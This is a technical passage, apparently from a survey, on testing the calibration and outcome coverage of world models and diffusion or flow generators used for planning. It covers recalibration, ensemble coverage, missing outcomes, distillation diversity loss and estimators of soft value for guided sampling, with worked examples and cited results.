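Some training methods make the predicted spread too small even with unlimited data. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, trains its model to predict values rather than complete states. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that MuZero's loss is flawed when the model is probabilistic. The paper calls a loss calibrated if minimising it recovers the correct model or value, not if predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

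The loss draws one outcome from the model and one from reality, and penalises the squared difference between their values. Suppose a model of option A can adjust only q, the probability of the large loss. Apart from a constant caused by the randomness of reality, the average penalty is

(11 − 110q)² + 12,100q(1 − q) = 121 + 9,680q

The first term on the left is the squared error in A's average reward, and the second is the variance of the model's samples. Their sum is lowest at q = 0, although the true probability is 0.1. Training would therefore remove the rare loss from the forecast and lead the planner to pick A.

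Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing several samples from the model, estimating their variance and subtracting it from the loss. In the example, only (11 − 110q)² remains, which is lowest when q is the true probability. This fixes the model's training, but the same loss cannot be used to learn correct values for individual states, because it matches only the average value over the states that might follow. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend a standard loss for the value function.

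They tested the correction on 1,000 small random environments, where it reliably gave the lowest error in predicted value except in almost deterministic environments. They then trained agents on seven tasks with simulated humanoid and dog bodies. Correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved performance on the humanoid tasks and made less difference on the dog tasks.

MuZero uses a deterministic model, which has no variance to shrink. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under mild continuity conditions, some deterministic model can give the correct expected value one step ahead even in a random environment. One example is the model that always predicts a reward of −1 for option A. In the experiments, random models did better on the dog tasks even though the simulator was deterministic, possibly because random models make it harder for the learned value function to exploit the model's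 errors.

Singh found a similar flaw in the training code of RWM-U, a world model of a walking robot. Each of the model's networks predicts a mean μ and a variance σ². The code draws a sample from the predicted Gaussian and penalises its squared distance from the real outcome y. On average, this penalty is (μ − y)² + σ², which is lowest at σ = 0. In a test with known noise, the network predicted a standard deviation 22 times too small. When Singh trained it on the likelihood instead, the ratio of predicted to true noise was 0.98.

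### Recalibrating a model

If the reliability curve is off the diagonal, a tester can often correct the probabilities without retraining the model. Malik and colleagues fit a small second model that converts each predicted probability to the observed frequency. In the drone example, this second model would relabel the predicted 10% quantile as 22% and the 90% quantile as 79%, which widens the forecasts.

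They tested the method on stock ordering for the 100 best-selling items of a supermarket chain in Ecuador. A network predicted demand, and a planner ordered perishable goods, losing one point for each unit that spoiled and one for each unit of demand it could not meet. This reward has a threshold where stock runs out, so the expected reward depends on the spread of demand as well as its average.

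| Planner | Spoiled units | Unmet demand | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 3,148 | 17,358 | 20,506 |
| Recalibrated forecasts | 7,466 | 9,327 | 16,793 |
| Stock 1.5 times expected demand | 13,699 | 11,817 | 25,516 |

Recalibration more than doubled the spoilage but almost halved the unmet demand, so the total loss fell by 18%. (The paper's text gives 14%, which does not match these totals.)

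Malik and colleagues also recalibrated a version of PETS. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the recalibrated version came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 time steps, using half as many samples as the previous leading method. On two other control tasks, it did at least as well as the original.

A third experiment used an algorithm that picks the option with the highest plausible reward, so that it also tries options it has little data on. This makes its choices depend directly on the spread. Recalibration made no significant difference on artificial data that fitted the algorithm's assumptions. On census data, which did not fit them, it raised the total reward from 208 to 604, out of a possible 1,200. All these experiments used models from 2019 or earlier, and none used a modern video world model.

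### Testing at each prediction distance

A planner feeds predictions back into the model, so errors can grow with each step. Singh measured how often outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the predictions from the five-member ensemble in the released version of RWM-U. The rate should be 68% if the ensemble's errors are Gaussian and its spread is correct, but it was 16% after one step and 4.6% after 100.

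The ensemble averages its members' predictions at every step and feeds the same average back to all of them. Their trajectories therefore cannot diverge, and the spread of their predictions does not reflect the accumulated error. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose to 33%. The members also share 89% of their parameters, which limits how much their predictions can differ.

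Despite the poor coverage, the ensemble's disagreement tracked its error closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over the first 100 steps, so disagreement may still be useful to warn of large errors. Multiplying all the spreads by one constant would not fix the coverage, because the factor needed rose from 6.6 at one step to 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps.

Singh therefore fitted a separate scaling factor for each distance on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. This brought the one-standard-deviation coverage to within ten percentage points of the target at every distance. But the range of two standard deviations, which should contain 95% of outcomes, contained only 84% at 100 steps. Large errors were more common than in a Gaussian distribution, and rescaling cannot change the distribution's shape.

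The correction was less reliable when Singh trained models and tested them on unseen episodes. At 100 steps, coverage across all episodes was 67%, almost exactly on target. But when Singh tested each fitted factor on each held-out part of the data at each distance, coverage was within ten points of the target in only 72 of 180 checks. The study covers one robot and one gait, and Singh trained no policy, so the effect of these errors on decisions is unknown.

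The growth in error can be milder. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) reports that calibration error generally increases as the model predicts further ahead, though the reliability curves stay fairly close to the diagonal.

### Testing on the planner's actions

Calibration is an average over the test cases, so it can change when the mix of cases changes. Suppose a robot's logged data consist of 90% gentle pushes and 10% hard ones. The model's 90% intervals contain the outcome for 95% of the gentle pushes but only 45% of the hard ones. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, so the model passes the calibration test. If a planner then uses hard pushes half the time, coverage falls to 70% with the same model and the same environment.

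Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured this effect on 192 recorded transitions of a real robot arm. They used *conformal prediction*, which finds the distance that contains 90% of the model's errors on held-out calibration data, then draws a region of that size around each new prediction. The calibration data was weighted towards small movements. As the test data shifted towards large movements, where the model's errors were bigger, coverage (the share of outcomes inside the predicted regions) fell from 90% to 82%, 69% and finally 55%.

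To correct this, they weighted each calibration error by how much more often its type of action occurs in the new mix than in the old one. Coverage returned to 91% under the strongest shift. The weights can come from a classifier trained to distinguish old states and actions from new ones, so the tester doesn't need to know the new outcomes. After weighting, though, 500 calibration samples carried only as much information as about 73 equally weighted ones. Capping the largest weights at five raised that number to 125, but coverage dropped to 84%.

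The experiment changed the mix artificially and covered predictions only one step ahead. Weighting cannot correct for actions that never occur in the recorded data, so the tester also has to execute some of the planner's choices and record the results.

Rare situations cause a similar problem even if the mix stays the same. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that good calibration overall does not guarantee good calibration in rare, safety-critical cases. If 20 of 1,000 test transitions involve contact with a person, errors in all 20 change overall coverage by at most two percentage points. Those cases need a separate test with enough examples.

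### Calibrated forecasts that are too vague

Suppose option A comes in two versions that occur equally often in the data. The first never leads to a loss of 100 and is worth 10. The second leads to that loss 20% of the time and is worth −12. A model that cannot tell them apart predicts a 10% chance of loss for both. This forecast is perfectly calibrated, because the loss occurs in 10% of cases. But the model values both versions at −1, so the planner chooses option B, worth 2, and incurs a regret of 8 whenever the first version is available.

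Malik and colleagues prove that a calibrated model gives the correct average value of a policy over the states and actions that the policy produces. In the example, −1 is the correct average for a policy that uses both versions equally often, but it is wrong by 11 points for each version. A planner needs the correct value of each option, which the theorem does not guarantee.

A proper score such as the Brier score, where lower is better, can detect the difference. The vague model has an average score of 0.09, while a model that correctly predicts 0% and 20% scores 0.08. The gap is small even though the better model would raise the planner's reward from 2 to 10 whenever the first version is available.

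Malik and colleagues argue that calibration matters much more than sharpness in model-based reinforcement learning. In the example, however, sharpness decides the choice. Malik and colleagues also acknowledge that an uncalibrated model can work well if it ranks the actions correctly, as the model that predicted a 40% chance of loss for A did.

Confidence estimates for video models can have low calibration error and still be poor at identifying which parts of a video have the largest errors. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a video model of robot arms to predict the probability that each small part of a frame is accurate to within a chosen tolerance. On DROID, a large robot dataset, the predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 7 percentage points on average. In 50 trials with changes such as unfamiliar objects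 and lighting, the difference was about 10 points. But the correlation between confidence and the size of the error was only −0.15 on DROID.

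## Checking whether the model leaves out possible outcomes

A model can pass a calibration test even if it never predicts an outcome that occurs 1% of the time. Leaving it out moves the reliability curve by at most one percentage point at any quantile, while sampling noise with 1,000 test cases moves the middle of the curve by about 1.6 points. Testers therefore have to check for missing outcomes separately.

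### Which omissions change a decision

In the earlier soft-value example, sample B had a 1% chance of a reward of 10 and otherwise got 0. Its soft value was about 5.4, compared with 2 for sample A. If the lookahead model never generates the endpoint with a reward of 10, B's soft value drops to 0 and a guided sampler wrongly favours A. B's expected reward falls only from 0.1 to 0.

By contrast, leaving out a possible loss changes the soft value less than it changes the expected reward. Suppose an option has a 10% chance of a reward of −10 and otherwise gives 0. Leaving out the loss moves the expected reward from −1 to 0, but the soft value only from −0.105 to 0.

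| Outcome that the model leaves out | True expected reward | True soft value | Either score without the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with probability 1% | 0.1 | 5.4 | 0 |
| −10 with probability 10% | −1 | −0.105 | 0 |
| −1,000 with probability 1% | −10 | −0.01 | 0 |

If the missing outcome has probability p and reward r, and all other outcomes have a reward of 0, the true soft value is

log(1 − p + p·eʳ)

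For a large loss, eʳ is almost zero and the soft value is close to log(1 − p), so leaving out a loss of any size changes the soft value by at most |log(1 − p)|. For a large gain, the soft value is roughly r + log p, which keeps growing with r. A missing gain starts to matter once r exceeds log(1/p), which is about 4.6 for a 1% outcome. Below that threshold, a 1% chance of a reward of 3 gives a soft value of only 0.17.

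Anyone guiding a generator by soft value should therefore look hardest for rare endpoints with high rewards. If a planner compares expected rewards instead, leaving out an outcome causes an error of p × r, whether the outcome is a gain or a loss, so a tester should first check the outcomes that would cause the largest errors.

Soft value is a poor guide to rare disasters even when the model includes every possible outcome, because a 10% chance of losing 10 barely lowers it. That suits a generator, which can still steer away from a bad endpoint in later steps, but not a robot, which can't control chance events such as a gust of wind.

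### Averaging several futures into one

A network that predicts a single value and is trained on squared error learns the average of the possible outcomes. If a car on ice is equally likely to swerve two metres left or right, the network predicts that it goes straight. A network that predicts a Gaussian also gets this wrong, because the best fit has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two metres. That gives the car a 38% chance of ending within one metre of the centre, even though it never ends there.

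*Learning Multimodal Transition Dynamics for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) describes this failure in an earlier model of the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. The ghosts choose a direction at random when they reach a junction. The model averaged the possible directions, so the ghosts in its predictions blurred and disappeared within a few frames.

Moerland and colleagues instead trained networks with a random hidden variable, which can select a different outcome each time. On a small grid with two randomly moving ghosts, these networks spread their predictions for each ghost over several squares while predicting the agent's own move with certainty. The researchers left planning with the networks to future work.

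Haghgoo, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminator Augmented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested planning on two simulated driving tasks. In IcyRoad, driving fast earns a bonus but is likely to make the car swerve off one side of the road or the other. In Intersection, an oncoming car turns left or right with equal probability, and if that car turns left, the agent must slow down to avoid a collision. They compared a single-Gaussian model with a mixture of Gaussians, which can have several peaks.

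With an ordinary planner, the mixture got more reward than the single Gaussian on IcyRoad (5.3 compared with 0.7) but less on Intersection (29.6 compared with 62.7). Each figure averages only three runs, and the single Gaussian's score on Intersection had a standard error of 22. Still, the results don't support the idea that a model that can represent both futures always leads to better choices.

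More recent work measures the missing futures directly. Porcher, Carion and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling*, built a simulation of two shapes in a box. Whenever a shape hits a wall, it either bounces normally or goes back the way it came, with equal probability, so the researchers could list every possible future. They defined two errors:

- *Precision error* is the average distance from each predicted future to the nearest real one. It is high if the model predicts futures that can't happen.
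- *Recall error* is the average distance from each real future to the nearest predicted one. It is high if the model leaves out futures that can happen.

| Model | Precision error | Recall error |
|---|---|---|
| Two deterministic models | 15.7 and 16.1 | 18.8 and 19.9 |
| Earlier stochastic model | 14.5 | 14.3 |
| FlowWM, their flow-based model | 4.35 | 4.28 |
| Real futures, for reference | 1.01 | 0.98 |

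The earlier stochastic model did little better than the deterministic ones, so adding randomness does not guarantee that a model will cover the possible outcomes. Recall error also doesn't measure how often a model generates each outcome, so a model that generates a common outcome only once in a thousand samples still scores well if that sample is among those drawn.

Porcher and colleagues also tested the models on real driving videos, where FlowWM's score for detecting objects in the predicted frames was 20.9, compared with 15.2 for the better deterministic model. But this score uses the best of three predictions, chosen after the outcome was known, and a planner has to act before then.

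### Why reweighting cannot restore a missing outcome

Haghgoo and colleagues also proposed a way to correct a model's forecasts without making the model more accurate. They train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish real transitions from those the model generates. If an ideal discriminator gives a transition a probability D of being real, D/(1 − D) is the ratio of its true probability to the model's. The planner multiplies these ratios along each imagined trajectory and uses the running product to weight the rewards.

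In the A/B example, option A has a 10% chance of the large loss. Suppose the model predicts 5%. The discriminator gives each generated loss a weight of 0.10/0.05 = 2 and each gain a weight of 0.90/0.95. The weighted average is then −1, which is correct.

If the model never generates the loss, there is no sample of it to give more weight to. The gains of 10 get a weight of 0.9, so A appears to be worth 9 and the planner still picks it over option B, which is worth 2. Haghgoo and colleagues state that the correction is unbiased only if the model can generate every outcome that occurs in reality. The average weight can reveal that an outcome is missing. It should be 1 but is 0.9 here, because the model leaves out an outcome with a 10% real probability. The average doesn't identify which outcome is missing.

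The researchers combined the discriminator with a change in training that gives more weight to recorded trajectories with higher rewards. This is meant to make the corrected value estimates less noisy.

| Method | IcyRoad, single Gaussian | IcyRoad, mixture | Intersection, single Gaussian | Intersection, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7 | 5.3 | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Reward-weighted training only | 0.9 | 4.6 | 31.4 | 31.3 |
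| Discriminator only | 4.9 | 3.3 | 87.8 | 60.2 |
| Both | 2.3 | 7.9 | 46.8 | 97.7 |

The full method scored highest on both tasks, but only with the mixture. Reward-weighted training without the discriminator halved the single Gaussian's score on Intersection. Haghgoo and colleagues suggest that this training makes the model more biased, which hurts performance if nothing corrects the bias during planning.

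### Training objectives that favour one peak

A model that can represent several peaks can still miss some of them if its training objective does not penalise missing them. Maximum-likelihood training minimises the *forward KL divergence*, the sum of p log(p/q) over all outcomes, where p is an outcome's true probability and q is the probability the model gives it. This sum is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an outcome that occurs.

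Several methods for speeding up generators instead minimise the *reverse KL divergence*, the sum of q log(q/p). This sum includes only outcomes that the model generates. If a model drops a 1% outcome and keeps the rest in proportion, its reverse KL divergence is −log 0.99, or about 0.01, so restoring the outcome would reduce the training loss only slightly.

Reverse KL is still lowest when the model matches every probability, but when the model can't do that, minimising reverse KL tends to make it cover a single peak. Suppose the two swerves of the car on ice each have a standard deviation of 20 cm, and the model must use one Gaussian. Covering only the left swerve gives a reverse KL of log 2, or about 0.7, while a wide Gaussian over both gives about 18. Training therefore produces a model that predicts only one swerve, so its forecasts look realistic but leave out half of what happens.

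The effect on the decision depends on which outcome the model still predicts. Either swerve takes the car off the icy road, so a planner whose model predicts only one of them still slows the car down. At the intersection, a model that predicts only right turns would show no danger, so the planner would drive into the cars that turn left.

Too little randomness at the start can also make a model leave out possible outcomes. Masked diffusion models start from a sequence of identical blank tokens and create variety by choosing tokens at random over many steps, but a one-step generator has no later steps. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Di[M]O*, address both causes by adding randomness to the starting tokens and allowing a mixture of forward and reverse KL as the training objective.

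Users can narrow the output further through *classifier-free guidance*, a setting that makes images follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the sampler computes one prediction with the prompt and one without, then exaggerates the difference. *CaliBench* lowered this setting on the one video model that lets users adjust it. The outcomes became less concentrated, but fewer of the videos showed a readable result.

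### How compression affects coverage

Diffusion models often need dozens of steps, which makes them slow lookahead models. *Distillation* trains a fast student model to replace the original model, the teacher, using only a few steps. Students often match or beat their teachers on standard benchmarks, which usually score one image per prompt.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, instead used *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k samples passes an automatic check. If c of n samples pass, the estimate for one prompt is

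1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The fraction is the chance that a random set of k samples contains no success.

Suppose a student always succeeds on half of the prompts and never on the rest, while its teacher succeeds 30% of the time on every prompt. With one sample per prompt, the student does better, 50% to 30%. With eight samples, the student is still at 50%, but the teacher's chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%.

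Wang and colleagues found this pattern in most of the models they tested. They compared five students with their teachers on four benchmarks, drawing 256 samples per prompt. Every student did better than its teacher with one sample, but the teacher overtook the student in 16 of the 20 comparisons as the number of samples grew. The other four involved LCM-SDXL, a student trained by *consistency distillation*, which teaches it to reach the same endpoint from different points on the teacher's path.

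On GenEval2, a benchmark of detailed prompts, the student Z-Image-Turbo never produced a mostly correct image for 17% of prompts, compared with 1% for its teacher. Errors in the automatic check do not explain the result. Wang and colleagues still found the crossovers they retested when they required two successes instead of one, and the check almost never passed images paired with the wrong prompts.

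These students differ in their teachers and training data as well as their objectives. Wang and colleagues therefore trained four-step students from the same teacher, FLUX.1-dev, on the same million images, with three different objectives:

| Method | Training objective | Coverage with 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| DMD2 | Match the teacher's output distribution, and make images hard to distinguish from real ones | Rose early in training, then fell |
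| ADD | Make images hard to distinguish from real ones | Peaked early and stayed below the teacher |
| MeanFlow | Match the teacher's average direction of movement | Rose throughout and finished above the teacher |

Compression therefore does not have to narrow the output, and the objective matters more than the number of steps. Coverage in DMD2 fell even at the weakest guidance setting, and stronger guidance made it fall further. Video generators showed a similar split. Students trained by distribution matching beat their teacher at first but lost their lead as the number of samples grew.

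Pass@k measures whether a model succeeds at least once in k attempts. A student that produced the same correct image every time would score 100%, so the researchers also measured how different the images were. On three prompts that SD3.5-Large and its student both always got right, the average distance between SD3.5-Large's images was 2.5 to 3.4 times the average distance between the student's.

### The first denoising step

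In some distilled models, most of the diversity disappears at the start. Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, estimated at each step the final image a model was heading towards. Distilled models settled much of the image's layout in their first step, while the original model needed about 30% of its steps to get as far.

They then ran the original model for the first step and the student for the rest. On five prompts, the average difference between images was 0.350 for this combination, 0.264 for the student alone and 0.337 for the original. The combination was as fast as the student alone, taking 0.64 seconds per image compared with 9.22 for the original, but it requires keeping both models in memory.

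Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the loss in more detail in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*. They measured diversity by generating ten images per prompt and comparing their features, extracted by the vision network DINOv3. A four-step student of SD3-Medium, trained by distribution matching, scored 0.214. Replacing only its first step with the teacher's steps over the same interval raised the score to 0.312. This increase was 91% of the gain they could get by replacing steps.

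The first step starts from pure noise. If it moves different noise samples to nearly the same place, the later steps receive nearly identical inputs. The experiment shows that the student's last three steps can still turn different starting points into different images.

Tang and colleagues used this to repair students without changing their existing parameters. Their method, ReSeed, adds a small set of learned constants to the network during the first step only. It trains these constants so that the step ends where the teacher would have ended from the same noise. For SD3-Medium, this adds 72,192 parameters, or 0.004% of the student's total.

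| Student of | Diversity before | Diversity after | Gain | Teacher's diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3-Medium | 0.214 | 0.294 | 37.1% | 0.269 |
| SD3.5-Medium | 0.236 | 0.328 | 39.3% | 0.283 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.158 | 0.234 | 48.3% | 0.242 |
| Wan2.1 (video) | 0.337 | 0.429 | 27.1% | 0.501 |

The repair adds at most 0.41% to generation time. It also lowered scores that predict human preference by 0.7% to 2.8% on the two SD3 models, and it made the videos match their prompts slightly less well.

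Two of the repaired students are more diverse than their teachers. A lookahead model should have the same spread as the model whose endpoints it predicts, even if someone browsing images may like the extra variety. Too much spread can distort a value estimate, for example by making a rare high reward look common. Tang and colleagues caution that greater diversity in their video test does not establish better coverage of content that fits the prompt.

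These studies measured image and video diversity, or success on a benchmark. Wang and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, and Gandikota and Bau did not measure how the loss affects value estimates or whether the repair improves them. The soft-value example shows that the effect could be large if the lost images include rare ones with high rewards, but it could be negligible if they would have scored about the same as those that remain.

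### How to test for missing outcomes

The basic test is again to sample repeatedly from one state and count the outcomes. A deterministic flow map, for instance, fails immediately because it returns the same endpoint every time.

For other models, the number of samples matters. An outcome with probability p appears at least once in n samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For this to reach 95%, n must be at least log 0.05 / log(1 − p):

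| Probability of the outcome | Samples needed to see it at least once with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If an outcome that occurs 1% of the time in reality never appears in 299 samples from the model, the model probably gives it less than a 1% chance, though not necessarily zero. If the outcome appears once, the model can generate it, but the probability it assigns could still be badly wrong.

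Smaller tests can detect only large omissions. *CaliBench* used 32 videos per scene, which was enough to show that the video model Veo 3.1 made a die land on the same face every time. Across the benchmark, 28 of the 44 combinations of model and scene with enough usable videos were significantly miscalibrated. But a roulette ball lands in the green pocket once in 37 spins on average, so even a perfect model would never show that result in 42% of sets of 32 videos.

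Inspecting the quality of samples doesn't reveal missing outcomes, because every sample comes from the outcomes the model kept. If a model drops a 1% outcome and gets everything else right, each of its samples still shows something that could really happen. Quality scores can even improve, as they did for the students that beat their teachers with one image per prompt. In Porcher and colleagues' terms, inspection measures precision, but missing outcomes reduce recall.

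To measure recall, a tester needs a list of the outcomes that should appear. With a simulator, the tester can build this list by resetting to the same state and running the simulator hundreds of times. For a distilled generator, the list can come from long rollouts of the original model, started from the same half-finished sample. The original model must add fresh noise along the way, since a deterministic sampler would produce the same outcome every time.

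Suppose the original model turns a blur into a cat in 10 of 300 runs, and the student model never does in 300. If both had the same chance of producing a cat, all ten cats would come from the original in only about one in a thousand tests. Comparing the two models can reveal outcomes that were lost in distillation, but not outcomes the original model never learned.

The test should cover half-finished samples at several stages, because a guided sampler needs predictions from all of them. All the coverage and diversity results above start from pure noise. If the system searches for high rewards, the tester can also score the endpoints with the system's reward function and plot each model's average best score among k samples against k. A student that leads at k = 1 but falls behind at k = 100 may be missing the endpoints that matter most for soft value.

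Outside a simulator, a tester usually sees only one real outcome from each state. If the model outputs probabilities, the tester can find missing outcomes by looking for held-out cases where the model gave the real outcome an extremely low likelihood. When the large loss in the A/B example occurs, the negative log-likelihood is −log 0.1, or 2.3, for a correct model and 13.8 for a model that gave the loss a one-in-a-million chance. If the model only generates samples, the tester can check whether any of several hundred samples comes close to the real outcome.

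Average likelihood can be misleading, so the worst cases are worth checking separately. In Moerland and colleagues' grid world, the network with the highest average likelihood on held-out data was not the closest to the true distribution, which they could calculate because they had programmed the ghosts.

A model can also get every step right but combine the steps wrongly. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) describes a video model for scenes that can develop in three ways: down, straight or up. Its samples covered the correct possibilities at each time step, but they jumped between the three from one step to the next, producing impossible sequences. Making one random choice for the whole sequence solved the problem. The tester therefore has to compare complete trajectories, not just the outcomes at each step.

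None of these tests can find an outcome that is missing from both the model and the reference data. Generating more samples does not help, and *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) warns that extra rollouts make over-optimism more likely, especially for actions that are rare in the training data. The tester therefore has to execute some of those rare actions.

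## Choosing how to estimate value when guiding a diffusion or flow model

At every step, a guided sampler needs the soft value V_t(x) of its half-finished sample x, or at least the gradient of V_t, the direction in which it rises fastest. Practical estimators use only one endpoint or a few instead of averaging over all of them:

| Estimator | Extra network evaluations per guided step | Main error |
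|---|---|---|
| Reward at the average endpoint | None | The average may never occur |
| Reward at a deterministic flow map's endpoint | 1 | One outcome counts as certain |
| N draws from a stochastic flow map | N | Small samples overshoot and miss rare outcomes |
| N full rollouts | N for every remaining step | The same, without the map's own errors |

The counts exclude gradients, which require an additional backward pass through the networks. Most of these errors remain even if the lookahead model is perfect, because they come from the procedure that turns endpoints into a value.

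### The reward at the average endpoint

A diffusion model already estimates the average endpoint, D_t(x) = E[X₁ | X_t = x], so r(D_t(x)) is the estimate of the soft value that takes the least compute. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), a common guidance method, follows the gradient of this estimate. The *Jensen gap* is the difference between the average reward of the endpoints and the reward of the average endpoint.

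Suppose one number x in a sample is still undecided and is equally likely to end at −1 or 1. If the reward is 3x², it is 3 at both endpoints, so the soft value is 3. Evaluating the reward at the average endpoint, x = 0, gives an estimate of 0. If the reward is instead 3 − 3x², the soft value is 0 and the estimate is 3.

DPS also uses ordinary value in place of soft value, which can only lower the estimate. The Jensen gap lowers it further if the reward curves upwards, as 3x² does, and raises it if the reward curves downwards. The gap is zero if the reward is linear, and for smooth rewards it shrinks as the endpoint becomes more certain. The error therefore tends to be largest early in sampling, when the model sets the coarse structure of an image.

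### How the error depends on the noise level

Kim (2026), in *VaLoP*, derives a formula for the gradient of the ordinary value, the expected reward. If x is a mixture of t parts clean sample and 1 − t parts noise, the gradient is

∇E[r(X₁) | X_t = x] = t/(1 − t)² · Cov[X₁, r(X₁) | X_t = x]

The covariance points toward endpoints with higher reward. DPS in effect replaces the reward with a linear approximation around the average endpoint, so its error is the same covariance, calculated for the part of the reward that the approximation omits.

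Another approach, used by the stitched value model StitchVM, is to train a network to predict the reward of a clean image from a noisy version of it. StitchVM is trained on dataset images with an empty prompt, whereas the generator makes images for a particular prompt. This mismatch matters little at low noise, when the noisy image almost determines the final image. At high noise, the gradient reflects the rewards of dataset images rather than those of the images the generator would produce.

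Kim tested both methods on the image generator SD3.5-Medium by measuring how much a single guided step raised HPSv2, a learned score of human preference. Steps at high noise raised the score less than half as much as steps at low noise. This is only indirect evidence that the methods are less accurate at high noise, because the exact gradient is unknown for a model of this size, and following it might also raise the score less at high noise. In a two-dimensional example where the exact value is known, the DPS gradient pointed further from the exact gradient as noise grew, and the learned value was least accurate at the highest noise.

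VaLoP takes a trial step towards the average endpoint, calculates the gradient of the learned value at that less noisy state, and translates the gradient back to the current state. This is the same as ordinary learned-value guidance if there is no trial step, and the same as DPS if the step goes all the way to the average endpoint. Scores were best when the trial step left 60% to 80% of the current noise. A faster version, VaLoP-Fast, trains a small network to do the translation.

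| Guidance towards HPSv2 on SD3.5-Medium | HPSv2 | GenEval | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.694 | not reported |
| DPS | 0.361 | 0.711 | 54.5 |
| StitchVM | 0.366 | 0.647 | 17.8 |
| VaLoP | 0.382 | 0.726 | 30.4 |
| VaLoP-Fast | 0.387 | 0.702 | 15.4 |

GenEval checks whether an image contains the objects, colours and positions that the prompt asks for. StitchVM raised the preference score, but its images followed their prompts less well than unguided ones. VaLoP improved both scores. But it still estimates the gradient of the ordinary value, which differs from the gradient of the soft value when guidance is strong.

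### One endpoint from a flow map

A deterministic flow map returns the endpoint that a deterministic sampler would reach. Scoring this endpoint avoids scoring a blend, because the map turns the blur that could become a dog or a cat into one animal or the other. However, *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) points out that no deterministic function of x can represent a whole distribution of endpoints.

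Sample B from earlier, with a 1% chance of a reward of 10, has a soft value of about 5.4. A deterministic map gives only one endpoint, so it estimates this value as 10 if that endpoint is the rare one with the reward and 0 if it is a common one.

### Several draws from a stochastic flow map

A stochastic flow map takes fresh noise as an extra input, so repeated calls from the same x give different endpoints z₁, …, z_N. The estimates are

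V_t(x) ≈ log[(exp r(z₁) + … + exp r(z_N)) / N]

∇V_t(x) ≈ w₁∇r(z₁) + … + w_N∇r(z_N), where w_k = exp r(z_k) / Σⱼ exp r(zⱼ)

Each ∇r(z_k) measures how the reward of that endpoint changes as x changes, with its noise held fixed.

Potaptchik and colleagues call such a map a meta flow map. To train it, they make two copies of a clean image and add independent noise to each. The first noisy copy serves as the half-finished sample. The network learns to move the second copy towards the clean image, using the first as an extra input. Many clean images could have produced the first copy, so the network learns the whole range of them. A second training loss trains it to reach a clean image in one step.

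Holderrieth and colleagues propose two kinds of stochastic map. Their Posterior Diamond Maps compress an existing generator into a network that samples endpoints in one jump. Their Weighted Diamond Maps need no new training if a deterministic flow map already exists. They add noise to x, which takes it back to an earlier stage, and jump to an endpoint from there. The resulting endpoints don't have the right probabilities, so the method has to reweight them. One term in the weights is

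−‖x − α_t z‖² / (2σ_t²),

which is very negative if x is not a plausible noisy version of the endpoint z. In a test with a reward for blue images, guidance without the correction turned almost everything blue, while the corrected version kept the image more realistic.

If the reward has no usable gradient, Potaptchik and colleagues offer an estimator that needs only its scores:

∇V_t(x) ∝ (w₁z₁ + … + w_N z_N) − D_t(x)

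This points from the average endpoint towards the reward-weighted average. It needs at least two draws, because a single draw has a weight of 1 whatever its reward.

In a handwritten-digit task, the target distribution contained several digits in fixed proportions. DPS produced too many of the most common digit, while both the gradient-based and gradient-free estimators came closer to the right proportions as the number of draws increased. The gradient-based estimator did much better on digits, but the gradient-free one was closer to the target distribution on a two-dimensional example with 128 draws.

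### Full rollouts

A full rollout runs the original generator from x to the end with fresh randomness. Repeating it N times gives N samples from the model's own distribution of endpoints given x, apart from small errors due to the finite step size. For a 28-step sampler, eight rollouts from every step require about 3,000 network evaluations, compared with about 220 for eight draws from a one-jump map. Gradient guidance also requires differentiating through every step of each rollout, which takes a lot of memory.

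Rollouts are most useful for checking an estimator that needs less compute. Potaptchik and colleagues ran 200 rollouts of 200 steps from each of a set of noisy cat images and used the results as reference values. Estimates from the meta flow map correlated better with these values than estimates from shorter rollouts did, when both used the same number of network evaluations per endpoint. But an estimator that was always 2 points too high, or that doubled every difference, could still correlate perfectly with the reference values, so a tester also has to compare the values themselves.

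### Why guidance with few draws overshoots

Guidance often produces high-reward samples that look unrealistic or nearly identical. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that this happens even with a perfect generator and a simple, correct reward if the sampler estimates the soft value from a few draws. Researchers had mostly blamed flaws in the reward function or the generator's training.

In one example, finished samples follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the reward is −λ(x − a)², where λ is the reward scale and a is the target at which the reward is highest. The correct tilted distribution is also Gaussian. Its mean lies a fraction 2λσ²/(1 + 2λσ²) of the way from μ to a, and its variance is σ²/(1 + 2λσ²).

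With one draw, the log and the exponential cancel, since log exp r(z) = r(z). The random differences between draws average out over many small steps, so the sampler follows the gradient of the expected reward instead of the soft value. The mean then moves a fraction

√(πλσ²) · exp(−λσ²) · erfi(√(λσ²))

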